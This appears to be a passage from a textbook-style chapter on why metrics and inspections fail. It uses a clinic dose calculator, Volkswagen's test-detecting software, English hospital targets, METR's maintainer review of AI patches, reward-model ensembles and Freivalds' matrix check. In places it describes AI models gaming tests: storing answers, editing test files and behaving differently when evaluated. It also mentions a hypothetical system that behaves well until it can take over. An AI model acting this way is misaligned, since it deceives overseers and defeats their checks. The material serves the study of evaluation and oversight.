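The most expensive inspection failure in this section happened because cars could detect the test, not because the inspection rate was low or the inspectors were dishonest. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* covers about 590,000 diesel cars that Volkswagen and its sister brands sold for the model years 2009 to 2016. Software in the cars detected emissions tests and switched the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog.

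The standard test follows a fixed laboratory procedure, so Volkswagen's software could easily detect it. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software used inputs including steering wheel position, speed, engine running time, and air pressure. These inputs closely matched the conditions of the federal test.

Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, a briefing for the US Congress, explains that the EPA already tested a few dozen cars a year in its own laboratory and picked some of them at random. Neither these tests nor the ones that manufacturers had to run on cars after production had revealed the problem. In the sampling formula, p was 1 for the affected models because every car had the software, but d was 0 because Volkswagen could predict how the EPA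 would test whichever car it picked. When d is 0, the chance of finding the fault is zero however many cars are tested.

Tests of only three cars on ordinary roads raised the alarm. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, commissioned the study from West Virginia University, and Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) published it there as *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. According to the ICCT's summary, the researchers put portable instruments in the cars and drove them on set routes in California. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and the other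 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, met the emissions targets, according to Yacobucci.

A high reading on the road did not by itself prove cheating, so an inspector had to know how far road emissions normally exceeded laboratory levels. Carder, one of the researchers, said in a statement from West Virginia University (2017) that emissions three or four times the laboratory level, averaged over a trip, would not have surprised the team. He took a factor of 20 as a sign that the emissions were being controlled differently, but left open whether regulators had agreed to this. The ICCT later reported that laboratory-certified light-duty diesel vehicles in major markets emitted an average of 2.3 times the limit in real use.

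Volkswagen first told the regulators that the cause was a software problem, which a voluntary recall would fix. It admitted to the test-detecting software only after the EPA and California's air regulator demanded an explanation, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The company later agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, or about $7,300 per car in total. If the people responsible expected no test to expose the software, the size of the penalty would hardly have mattered to them, because the expected penalty, qdF, is zero when d is zero.

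The EPA responded by making its testing less predictable. It told manufacturers in a letter that, in addition to the standard cycles, it might test any vehicle under driving conditions that could reasonably occur in normal use (EPA, 2015).

A dose calculator could detect a test in a similar way. If the pharmacist runs twenty hidden cases within a minute, while real patients arrive one at a time through the day, the program could give careful answers only to the fast batch. AI models may also behave differently when tested. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes models that learn to look good under evaluation, and recognising an evaluation would be one way for a model to do so.

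The clinic can avoid giving such clues by choosing doses from last week's records. The program calculated those doses before anyone knew which ones the pharmacist would pick. A late draw can still look unfair if people suspect the checker of choosing whom to examine. Manheim suggests fixing the rules of a random draw in advance and holding the draw at the end of the period.

### What a penalty means for an AI system

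A supplier can read a contract, estimate the risk and decide to work honestly before anyone has fined it. Penalties affect an AI system in other ways, mainly through training or replacement.

In training, a developer can subtract reward when an inspection exposes cheating. The inequality still roughly predicts which behavior training will favor, even if the model knows nothing about the penalty. In the earlier example of an agent rewarded for passing forty cases, storing the answers was worth 39 units and writing the correct formula was worth 30, so g is 9. If the developer tests one program in ten on new patients, which exposes stored answers almost every time, the penalty has to exceed 90 units.

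A large but rare penalty works less well in training than the formula predicts. If q is 10% and d is 0.04, a model that cheats on a hundred programs has a 67% chance of never receiving a penalty, and until it receives one, every reward favours cheating. A developer cannot fix this by announcing a bigger penalty, although a clinic might do so with a supplier.

Training on inspections may also shift the model from tricks that the inspector recognises, which are penalised, to tricks that the inspector misses, which keep their full reward. Olken's officials may have made a similar shift, from overstating materials to hiring relatives. This is another reason to raise d before raising F.

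If the clinic replaces the agent with another, the company that sells the replaced agent bears most of the loss. This gives the company a reason to train the next version differently, but it doesn't change the program the clinic already has. Neither route works against Garrabrant's extreme example, a system that behaves well until it has the power to take over. Once it had that power, nobody could retrain or replace it, so F would be zero.

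### What random inspection can do about each failure

Random inspection corrects a score inflated by **regressional** Goodhart in the same way a hidden test does. It also has the advantage that real doses go to each kind of patient in the right proportion. Inspection can't deter this failure, because the inflation comes from luck rather than from anything the producer chose to do.

**Extremal.** Inspection finds these failures quickly if they affect many patients, as a lookup table's failures do. If they affect an unusual group, the pharmacist can sample that group separately, but has to suspect it first. Suppose one dose in 500 goes to a light patient with failing kidneys and the calculator gets half of those doses wrong. The fault affects 0.1% of all doses, and finding it with 95% confidence takes 2,995 inspections across the whole clinic but only five within the group.

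**Causal.** Patching or deleting the failing test cases raises the score without changing the doses real patients receive. A sample of real doses therefore exposes the fault if it is common enough. If the inspector relies on another stand-in, such as whether the paperwork is in order, the producer can improve the paperwork instead of the doses.

**Adversarial.** Random inspection is most useful here because it can discourage a producer from cheating. That requires a penalty the producer cares about, an inspector who can recognise the cheating and has no reason to hide it, and a procedure the producer cannot detect. The inspector also has to look at what the producer might exploit. The drug manufacturer whose calculators always round up within the permitted tolerance would pass every inspection. But if the pharmacist notes the direction of each difference, the pattern will show. A program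 that rounds either way equally often has about a one-in-a-million chance of rounding up all twenty randomly chosen doses. Such a result does not prove a motive, but it gives the clinic a good reason to ask the manufacturer why it happened.

Some faults are too rare to find by sampling. An inspector would have to check about 300,000 doses to have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects one in 100,000. A clinic that gives a hundred doses a week would need almost 58 years to reach that number, even if the pharmacist rechecked every dose. A large hospital group could get there sooner by pooling its records, but if the fault can kill, someone has to look for it by means other than sampling.

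## Wider metrics

The clinic's pharmacist can deliberately enter a patient whose age is missing and score how the calculator responds, instead of waiting for one to appear in a random sample. This adds a measure, as is commonly advised when a single score has become unreliable.

The advice to widen metrics can mean adding measures of the same quality or measuring more qualities. Ten pharmacists could each write forty dose cases, which would give the manager ten measures of whether doses are correct. Or one pharmacist could measure other qualities, such as whether the calculator rejects an impossible weight. Using ten sets of dose cases averages out their individual errors, but it doesn't test what the calculator does when an age is missing. Even a rough measure of how it handles faulty entries would test that.

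### Ten measures of the same quality

Suppose the error in each measure has a variance of 1. A share c of that variance comes from something that all the measures have in common, such as the same dosing table, and the rest is independent from one measure to the next. Averaging k measures divides the independent part by k. It does nothing to the shared part, because every measure contains the same error. The average therefore has an error variance of

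c + (1 − c)/k

With ten measures and c = 0.3, this is 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37. The figure never falls below 0.3, however many measures the clinic adds.

For the manager who picks the best of a hundred programs, the formula gives these results:

| Measures averaged | Error variance, c = 0 | Winner's average quality | Error variance, c = 0.3 | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.77 | 1.00 | 1.77 |
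| 2 | 0.50 | 2.05 | 0.65 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 2.39 | 0.37 | 2.14 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 2.50 | 0.31 | 2.19 |

Averaging helps the manager choose a better program, whereas the hidden test only corrected the estimate. With ten measures and c = 0.3, the winner's chance of meeting the safety threshold of 2 rises from 37% to about 61%. If the ten measures were independent, it would be about 90%.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) derives the same formula for panels of AI judges, which are models that score other models' answers. Dividing 1 by the error variance gives the number of independent judges that a panel is equivalent to. Ten judges with c = 0.3 are equivalent to 2.7 independent judges.

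Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much nine language models from seven developers share their errors. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more models like them could not raise that above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

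Some pairs were hard for everyone, but according to Kohli's analysis, this explains only a small part of the shortfall. Even when all nine models gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9% of the time.

As with two tests, the manager cannot spot a shared error by comparing the scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal it without further assumptions. Suppose some programs are five points worse than the manager thinks, but every measure overrates them by an extra five points. The scores would be the same as if the manager were right. Disagreement between measures reveals only their separate errors. To detect a shared error, the manager needs something from outside the panel, such as doses that a specialist has confirmed.

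### Ensembles of reward models

AI developers have tried averaging the scores of several reward models. A group of reward models whose scores the developer combines is called an *ensemble*. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues built ensembles of five models that differed only in the random choices made during their final training. A larger reward model stood in for human judgement, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. In one version, Coste and colleagues made a quarter of the training labels wrong to imitate disagreement among human raters.

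They compared the plain average of the five scores with two more cautious rules, one that takes the lowest score and one that subtracts a penalty when the five disagree. If four models correctly give an answer 2 points and the fifth wrongly gives it 12, the average is 4 but the lowest score is 2. With up to 12,500 answers to choose from, stronger selection did not lower quality under the cautious rules, but it did under the plain average when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, where the reward changes the model itself, the cautious rules reduced the problem, but removing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

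Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using preferences collected from people. They trained some ensembles of reward models from a single base model and others from five base models, each trained from a different random seed. On a summarising task, they used single reward models and ensembles to pick the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model judged whether the pick beat a summary from the original system. The pick won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with ensembles from one base model and 90% with ensembles from five.

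More varied ensembles of reward models did better, but some failures persisted in all of them. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat assistant against an ensemble, the share of its answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the human data to roughly half. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble rewarded quality, and became short and left out numbers when it rewarded factual accuracy. Every model in the ensemble rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models all extrapolated in the same wrong way, far from their training examples.

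Recent evidence suggests that averaging several judges' scores helps modestly. Afrin and Shihab had five AI judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The average of all five picked a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than single judges did. It found one for 10% of the problems, although 37% had a correct answer among the 32. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average. The model that wrote the answers was small and rarely right, so stronger models might give a different result.

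### What happens to the qualities nobody measures

Measuring more qualities can draw effort away from those that still have no measure. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the classic explanation in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Paying for results makes people work harder, but it also affects which parts of the job they work on. If only some parts earn a reward, people shift effort to them from the rest.

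Suppose a programmer divides time between the dose formula, which the clinic tests, and the handling of faulty entries, which it does not. The calculator needs both, so let its value be the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other. The programmer might respond to a bonus for passing the dose cases like this:

| Bonus | Hours on the formula | Hours on faulty entries | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
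| None | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Small | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| Large | 15 | 1 | 15 |

With the large bonus, the programmer works the most but produces the worst calculator. If the clinic could measure both tasks and reward them equally, the programmer might divide the same sixteen hours into eight hours on each, for a value of 64. If it cannot measure the handling of faulty entries, it may do better with a small bonus or a fixed fee. It could also give the two tasks to different people, so that a bonus for one does not take hours from the other.

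An AI agent's designs involve trade-offs, even though the agent does not run out of hours in the same way. For example, a calculator that accepts every entry never rejects a valid one, so a test that uses only valid entries favours a program with no input checks. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models such trade-offs. In the model, a person cares about several qualities, but a robot's score includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one quality eventually means less of another.

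They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted quality is at its lowest possible value there. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could score higher by reducing it slightly and using the freed resources to improve a measured quality.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement. If these two start at 1 each and the others at 7, the system passes through the following stages:

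| Stage | Each rewarded quality | Each omitted quality | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, while the true value rises and then falls below where it began. If the designers added a third quality to the score, the system would end with three qualities at 5.77 and a true value of 17.3. A wider metric helps here because losing the fourth quality completely lowers the true value by only a few points.

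Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that optimizing a fixed score that omits even one quality can lead to a loss of any size. This holds if pushing any quality far enough eventually does more harm than good, and if the omitted quality can fall far enough. For example, a clinic that measures nine out of ten qualities has little protection if poor performance on the tenth can kill a patient.

They suggest that the designers change the score as the work proceeds. In their example, raising a quality by one point uses fewer resources when its level is low than when it is high. The designers are therefore right to reward revenue and engagement at first, but should stop or switch once all four qualities reach 5. This works if the robot wastes nothing and does not change things too quickly for people to react. It also requires the designers to know all the qualities they care about and what each is worth.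 *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that designers routinely cannot write a complete specification, for much the same reasons that contracts never cover every case.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

Bevan and Hood (2006) studied how English hospitals reacted to government targets in the 2000s. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, summarise the three kinds of gaming that they describe, all familiar from Soviet factories:

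- Ratchet effects: managers avoid doing much better than the target, since next year's target may be based on this year's result.
- Threshold effects: results crowd around the target.
- Output distortions: managers meet the target at the expense of something important that nobody measures.

Emergency departments had a target for how long patients waited. To meet it, some hospitals cancelled planned operations and moved the staff to the emergency department, as the multitask argument predicts. Counting cancelled operations would have revealed this. Some hospitals also kept patients queueing in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. These tricks changed the figures without getting anyone treated sooner, and counting cancelled operations would not have revealed them.

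According to official figures, hospitals saw 90% of emergency patients within four hours. When researchers surveyed patients, only 69% said they had been seen in that time. Like the national exam in Kentucky, the survey came from a source that had no target to meet. Patients can misremember, and they may have started counting at a different moment than the hospitals did. Even so, the 21-point gap was a good reason to look at how hospitals measured waiting times.

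### Code that passes the tests but not the reviewer

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of what software tests leave out. It used SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real software faults. A model's repair, or *patch*, is useful in practice only if it is accepted by the project's maintainers, who decide which changes go into the code.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in the benchmark to review patches without being told whether a person or a model had written them. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 of the 500 faults. Most of these patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches written by people and accepted only about 68% of them, even though the projects had accepted all of them years before.

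METR therefore treated 68% as the top of the scale, so a 34% acceptance rate counted as 50%. On this scale, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Averaged over the models, the test score was 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch. Some patches did not fix the fault or contained bugs, and some broke other parts of the program. More or better tests might have caught both problems, since the tests were meant to check whether the repair worked. The third reason was poor code quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's standards. Adding more tests of the program's behaviour would not measure code quality.

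The difference affects how much progress a model seems to have made. Claude 4 Opus had fewer patches that failed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but many more whose only problem was code quality, and the maintainers' acceptance rate hardly changed. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly in code quality, while GPT-5 was much weaker in code quality than the Anthropic models.

METR does not conclude that the models cannot write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise after feedback, and better instructions might fix many of the problems. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the old human patches. The newest model tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and later ones may do better. The gap varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, and METR found only weak evidence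 that the gap was growing over time.

METR may have overstated the gap by assuming that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. In a small check covering 27 faults, METR found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. But OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark had found many tests that reject working repairs, at least among the problems that models often fail. If such tests were also common in METR's sample, maintainers would have accepted some of the failed patches, and the true gap would be smaller.

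### What a wider set of measures costs

Even a crude measure of a neglected quality can be worth adding. Manheim points out that if reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science, art and physical education don't count at all. People quickly optimise whatever is easy to measure, so adding a rough measure of those subjects may help more than improving the reading test.

Each new measure also adds work, because someone has to figure out how a producer could game it. A long list makes it harder for an honest producer to tell what matters most. If the clinic scores thirty qualities, a supplier may not know which to improve first.

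Combining the measures into one total brings back part of the original problem. A calculator that gets 100% of doses right and handles 40% of faulty entries correctly averages 70%, and so does one that scores 70% on both. Thomas and Uminsky recommend looking at several measures side by side instead of combining them into one number. The clinic could set a separate minimum for each quality, so that a high score on one cannot make up for a low score on another. Manheim supports minimum standards because they reduce the pressure to push any one measure to an extreme, but he notes that people may stop improving once they reach the standard. Airlines, for example, can come to treat limits on crew working hours as targets and schedule up to them.

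The checker can also choose some of the measures after the work is finished. Suppose the clinic announces ten qualities and says it will decide whether to accept the calculator by testing three of them, drawn at random after delivery. If the supplier neglects one quality, there is a 30% chance that the clinic will test it. With two neglected, the chance that the clinic will test at least one rises to 53%. The clinic only has to run three measurements, and each can stay simple.

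Suppliers may find this unfair, since one that does good work in seven areas could lose the contract to another whose weak areas were not picked. They also get feedback late. If the manager picks the three qualities personally, the choice may just justify a decision the manager has already made. Manheim suggests leaving only part of the metric (such as the weights) open, being transparent about the process, and giving the choice to someone not directly involved. None of this protects a quality missing from the original ten.

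### How a non-expert can find the missing quality

Comparing the existing measures will not show the manager what they all leave out. If none of them covers faulty entries, they all overrate a program that handles such entries badly. Afrin and Shihab show that this kind of shared error cannot be detected from the scores, so the manager has to look for it elsewhere.

Wider metrics can come from the people who use the work. Thomas and Uminsky quote the data scientist Chris Wiggins, who argues that nobody can predict everything users will experience, or therefore know in advance which metrics will capture it. They recommend collecting users' own accounts and involving the people whom a system affects most. A nurse who tries the calculator for a day on invented patients may notice that it keeps the previous patient's weight on the screen.

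The manager can also run a *pre-mortem*, which Manheim recommends. In a pre-mortem, people assume that a plan has failed and explain how. The manager might tell the staff that the calculator passed every test and a patient still received a dangerous dose, then ask what went wrong. A nurse might say that someone typed the weight in pounds, and the pharmacist might say that the patient was taking a second drug. Each answer suggests something to measure, and neither requires knowing how to program.

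Another method is to look for changes nobody asked for. Eisenstein and colleagues found the failures that remained by comparing the models' outputs with the human examples on features such as length and the use of lists and numbers. The manager could list the differences between an early version of the calculator and the final one. If the final version shows three times as many warnings or no longer asks for confirmation, the agent may have sacrificed something the score does not include.

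These methods find qualities that users can notice. The poor code quality in METR's study might not affect any dose until the guideline changes and a programmer has to update the calculator. Nurses could use the calculator for a year without complaint. METR learned about the problem by asking people who maintain such code for a living.

### Verdicts for both kinds of measure

| Failure | More measures of the same quality | Measures of further qualities |
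|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Reduce the error, but only down to the shared part | Help when the score had missed a quality that matters |
| Extremal | Help if the measures fail on different programs | Protect the qualities they cover and no others |
| Causal | Weaken a trick that moves only some of the measures | Can expose the trick's side effects |
| Adversarial | Force the producer to fool more measures | Leave fewer places to exploit, though the producer may know which remain |

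For **regressional** failure, ten measures are worth paying for only if their errors differ, for instance because the pharmacists work from different references.

**Extremal** failures depend on the same condition. A lookup table with the answers to one of ten sets of cases averages about 10% across all ten, so a program that actually solves the cases easily beats it, but a table with the answers to all ten sets averages 100%. When a metric is widened to measure more qualities, strong optimisation exploits whichever qualities are still unmeasured.

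When the failure is **causal**, the rule for combining scores matters. If an agent raises one of ten scores by 50 points without improving the calculator, the average rises by 5 points. If the clinic goes by the lowest score, the agent gains nothing unless the score it raised was the lowest. Neither rule helps if the agent can edit the test file. Measuring more qualities helps if the trick damages one of them, so a count of cancelled operations would have helped in the English hospitals.

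An **adversarial** producer can study the list of metrics and look for what it omits. If the clinic starts to measure the direction of rounding, the drug manufacturer could make the calculator round evenly but recommend the manufacturer's own brand when a cheaper version would do, until the clinic thinks to measure that too.

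## What results alone can and cannot establish

Every metric the clinic adds still scores the calculator on particular cases, and sooner or later a patient arrives who resembles none of them. A short argument turns this into a general limit on judging by results:

1. An outcome check uses the results on some set of cases.
2. Two pieces of work that give the same results on those cases get the same verdict.
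3. The two can still differ on other cases, by accident or by design.
4. The check therefore cannot tell them apart.

Suppose one dose calculator is correct for every patient and another is wrong only for patients aged 83. Both pass any test that includes no 83-year-old. A manager who accepted one and rejected the other after such a test would have to be relying on something besides the results, such as knowledge of who wrote each calculator.

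*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) develops the argument for AI systems whose behaviour may depend on signs that they are being evaluated. If two hypotheses about how a system behaves in all situations predict the same test results, no rule for interpreting those results can distinguish between them. Good behaviour on a finite set of tests therefore shows only that the system is one of those that behave well on these tests, and some of those may behave badly elsewhere. This problem can arise without deception, because a system that has merely overfitted to the test format gives the same results as one that is faking good behaviour.

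The theorem assumes that systems with such split behaviour are among the possibilities. Santos-Grueiro also stresses that tests remain useful for finding faults and for bounding behaviour under the tested conditions.

Two hypotheses that no test can separate need not be equally likely. Suppose the manager starts out 90% confident that the calculator has the right formula, 9% that its formula is badly wrong, and 1% that the program is right only for the kinds of patient in the tests. Forty passes practically rule out the badly wrong formula, which raises the manager's confidence in the right one to about 99%. But the odds between the right formula and the narrow program are still 90 to 1, and four thousand more cases of the same kinds wouldn't change them. If the manager had started with even odds between those two, perhaps because the agent's reward depended on passing, the odds would have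 stayed even. The manager has to base these odds on something other than the test results.

### How far more cases help

Even for a calculator as small as the clinic's, the pharmacist would need about 62 working weeks to work out the correct dose for every possible patient, at five minutes for each of the 29,565 doses. A second calculator could supply the answers in seconds, but a clinic that trusted it would have little need for the first.

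Even a complete list covers only what the program does with each entry on its own. A program can also respond to the date or to earlier entries, as when the previous patient's weight stays on the screen. There are about 874 million ordered pairs of patients, and a program can depend on histories much longer than two entries.

Unpredictable test cases weaken the argument more, because the agent can't confine its faults to untested patients if it doesn't know which patients the pharmacist will test. Watching the calculator in use also adds cases that nobody at the clinic would have invented. Both methods can still miss a fault that is rarely triggered, and neither protects patients from harm that appears long after acceptance or cannot be undone.

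*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) analyses triggers that are rare in testing and common in use. If a fraction ε of test cases contains the trigger, an evaluator who runs m cases will see it in about mε of them. The paper shows that while mε is small, no evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs can reliably estimate the risk in use. With 1,000 test cases and a trigger that occurs once in 1,000, mε is one, but there is a 37% chance that no case contains the trigger. The paper also proves, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that some planted behaviour escapes every efficient test based only on inputs and outputs.

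A trigger can arise by accident. For example, the calculator might begin to mix up records once it has stored 10,000 doses. Acceptance tests would never reveal this fault, because each one starts with an empty file. At a hundred doses a week, the fault would appear after about two years and might then affect every patient. The pharmacist's weekly recalculation would then catch it quickly, because it would no longer be rare. If the trigger is also rare in use, a sample of doses could miss the fault. A program that recognises inspections, as Volkswagen's did, can avoid the check altogether.

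### Harm that comes late or cannot be undone

Some overdoses may do no visible damage for years. If the damage takes five years to appear, the clinic will have given 26,000 doses before it sees the first case. If 1% of those were too high, 260 were overdoses, and withdrawing the calculator then won't help the patients who received them.

The pharmacist could have caught these errors much earlier by recalculating the doses, unless the dosing table itself was wrong. If the table set doses too high for elderly patients, the mistake would eventually be discovered only through harm to their kidneys.

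The clinic might not recognise the pattern even then. If 5% of elderly patients develop kidney damage without the wrong doses and 6% develop it with them, a clinic with 500 such patients would expect 30 cases instead of 25, but chance alone moves the number up or down by about five. Penalties are also weaker when harm appears late, because the clinic has to trace the damage to the calculator and find a supplier that still exists and can pay.

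A trial period with a few patients reduces how many people an error can hurt, but a one-year trial can't reveal kidney damage that takes five years to appear. The clinic could look for an early sign instead, such as a change in a blood test after a month. That sign is another stand-in for the goal, and someone with medical knowledge has to judge whether it predicts kidney damage at the doses the calculator recommends.

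Finding the fault quickly may not be enough if the harm is irreversible. A check that finds the fault after twenty patients has limited the damage to twenty headaches if a headache is all a wrong dose causes. But if the first wrong dose kills, the check has to find the fault before anyone uses the calculator, so the manager cannot count on learning from experience.

### Work the buyer cannot judge even after use

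Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, classes clothes as *search goods*, which people inspect before they buy, and wine as an *experience good*, which people judge by drinking it. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Darby and Karni added *credence goods*, whose quality the buyer cannot fully judge even after use. Standard examples are car repairs and medical treatment, where the seller both diagnoses the problem and sells the remedy. The customer can typically judge afterwards whether the service was sufficient, but not whether it was necessary (Chiu and Karni, 2020, *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*).

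Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, model this with a problem that is either minor or major and a treatment that is either cheap or expensive. If the clinic's calculator stops working and the supplier offers to repair it, there are four possibilities:

| | The calculator needed a small fix | The calculator needed a rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| **The supplier made a small fix** | It works | It still fails |
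| **The supplier rewrote it** | It works | It works |

The clinic is satisfied in three cases out of four. A failure shows that the supplier did too little, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call *undertreatment*. Success does not show whether the supplier did too much (*overtreatment*) or made a small fix and charged for a rewrite.

Paying only when the calculator works protects the clinic from undertreatment, but not from false billing or unnecessary work. The clinic can prevent false billing by asking for evidence of what the supplier did, as car owners ask mechanics for the replaced part. But even if the evidence shows that the supplier rewrote the calculator, the rewrite may have been unnecessary.

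Prices can remove the motive for overtreatment. If a small fix costs the supplier $500 and sells for $1,000, while a rewrite costs $5,000 and sells for $8,000, the supplier earns $2,500 more by recommending the rewrite. If both prices include a $1,000 profit, the supplier has nothing to gain from a false diagnosis. Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that a market will settle on such prices under certain conditions. Customers must be alike, stay with the supplier who made the diagnosis, and be able to verify which treatment they received. They must also know what each treatment costs the supplier, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call "a very strong assumption".

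Chiu and Karni reach a gloomier result in a market with two suppliers, waiting times and second opinions. Customers in their model pay only if the service fixes the problem, so the outcome check works perfectly, but no equilibrium is free of fraud. The two models differ on whether competition can keep experts honest. But in both, a customer who checks only that the repair worked cannot tell an honest expert from one who sold more than was needed.

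Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This is consistent with surgeons overtreating patients who cannot judge the advice, but doctors' families may also differ in their health or their attitudes to surgery.

A language model can be the expert in such a market. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) points out that people who rely mainly on one for expert knowledge cannot adequately evaluate its expertise. The paper describes liability as the only institution that reliably sustains these markets, but notes that real markets enforce it imperfectly.

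The buyer may also care how the producer worked. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a paper by the developers of the Qwen language models, notes that software tests usually examine only the final state of the code. The same repair passes whether an agent found the fault itself or copied the published solution. Similarly, correct doses for all 29,565 patients would not reveal whether an agent had sent patient records to an outside service while writing the calculator.

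### Freivalds' check: a test with no gap

For some work the argument fails, because a check on a few random cases catches almost any difference. The best example is the multiplication of *matrices*, which are tables of numbers. To get an entry in the product AB, you take a row of A and a column of B, multiply them number by number and add up the results. Suppose a producer returns a table C and claims that C = AB, where each table has n rows and n columns. The Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check this in 1977:

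1. After the producer has delivered C, toss a coin n times and write the results as a column r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result. This gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two answers differ. If they agree, repeat with new coin tosses.

A correct C always passes, because A(Br) equals (AB)r. Now let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). Their product has the rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the producer returns (4, 6) and (10, 13). The four possible columns give:

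| r | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | Reject |
| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | Reject |

Half of the columns expose the error, and the same reasoning guarantees at least half for a wrong answer of any size. If C is wrong, the table of errors, D = C − AB, contains a nonzero number d in some row i and column j. When the checker multiplies D by r, row i gives s + d if coin j came up one and s if it came up zero, where s depends only on the other coins. Since d isn't zero, s and s + d cannot both be zero, so at least one of the two results of coin j exposes the error, however the other coins land.

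One round therefore misses a wrong answer with probability at most 1/2, and twenty independent rounds all miss it with probability at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million. Multiplying two tables with a thousand rows and columns the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, while twenty rounds of the check take at most 60 million.

Spot checks of single entries would be nearly useless here. If one entry in the million is wrong, recomputing twenty random entries has a 0.002% chance of finding it. Freivalds' check does so well because each round combines all the entries, so one error affects half of the possible tests. Doses lack this structure, because an error for one patient leaves the results for all the others unchanged.

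The bound holds for every wrong C, so a skilled and hostile producer has no better chance of passing a wrong answer than a careless one, provided that the coin tosses stay private until it has delivered C. If the producer in the example had known that r would be (1, 1), it could have returned the rows (5, 5) and (10, 12). This wrong answer would have passed because each row has the right total.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that an inexact metric always diverges from the goal under selection. Freivalds' check leaves practically no room for this because it directly tests the goal, which is whether C equals AB. The link between passing and being correct doesn't break at high scores, and a producer can raise its chance of passing above the bound only by returning the right answer.

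A wrong table can still pass by luck if the checker tries many candidates. Among a million wrong tables, the chance that at least one passes all twenty rounds could be as high as 61%. Twenty more rounds bring that chance below one in a million. But extra rounds don't help a clinic that has put the wrong numbers into A.

Some other calculations allow a related defence against rare triggers. Suppose a program should multiply any six-digit number by seven and return the last six digits. To get the answer for x without revealing x, the user picks a random six-digit number r, submits x + r and then r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. (All sums keep only their last six digits.) Each submitted number is random, so a program that answers them separately has no information about x. If the program is wrong for one input in a thousand, the combined answer has at most a two-in-a-thousand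 chance of being wrong, even if x is one of the inputs it gets wrong. Real dosing rules have thresholds and exceptions, so the clinic cannot disguise a patient like this.

### Machine-checked proofs

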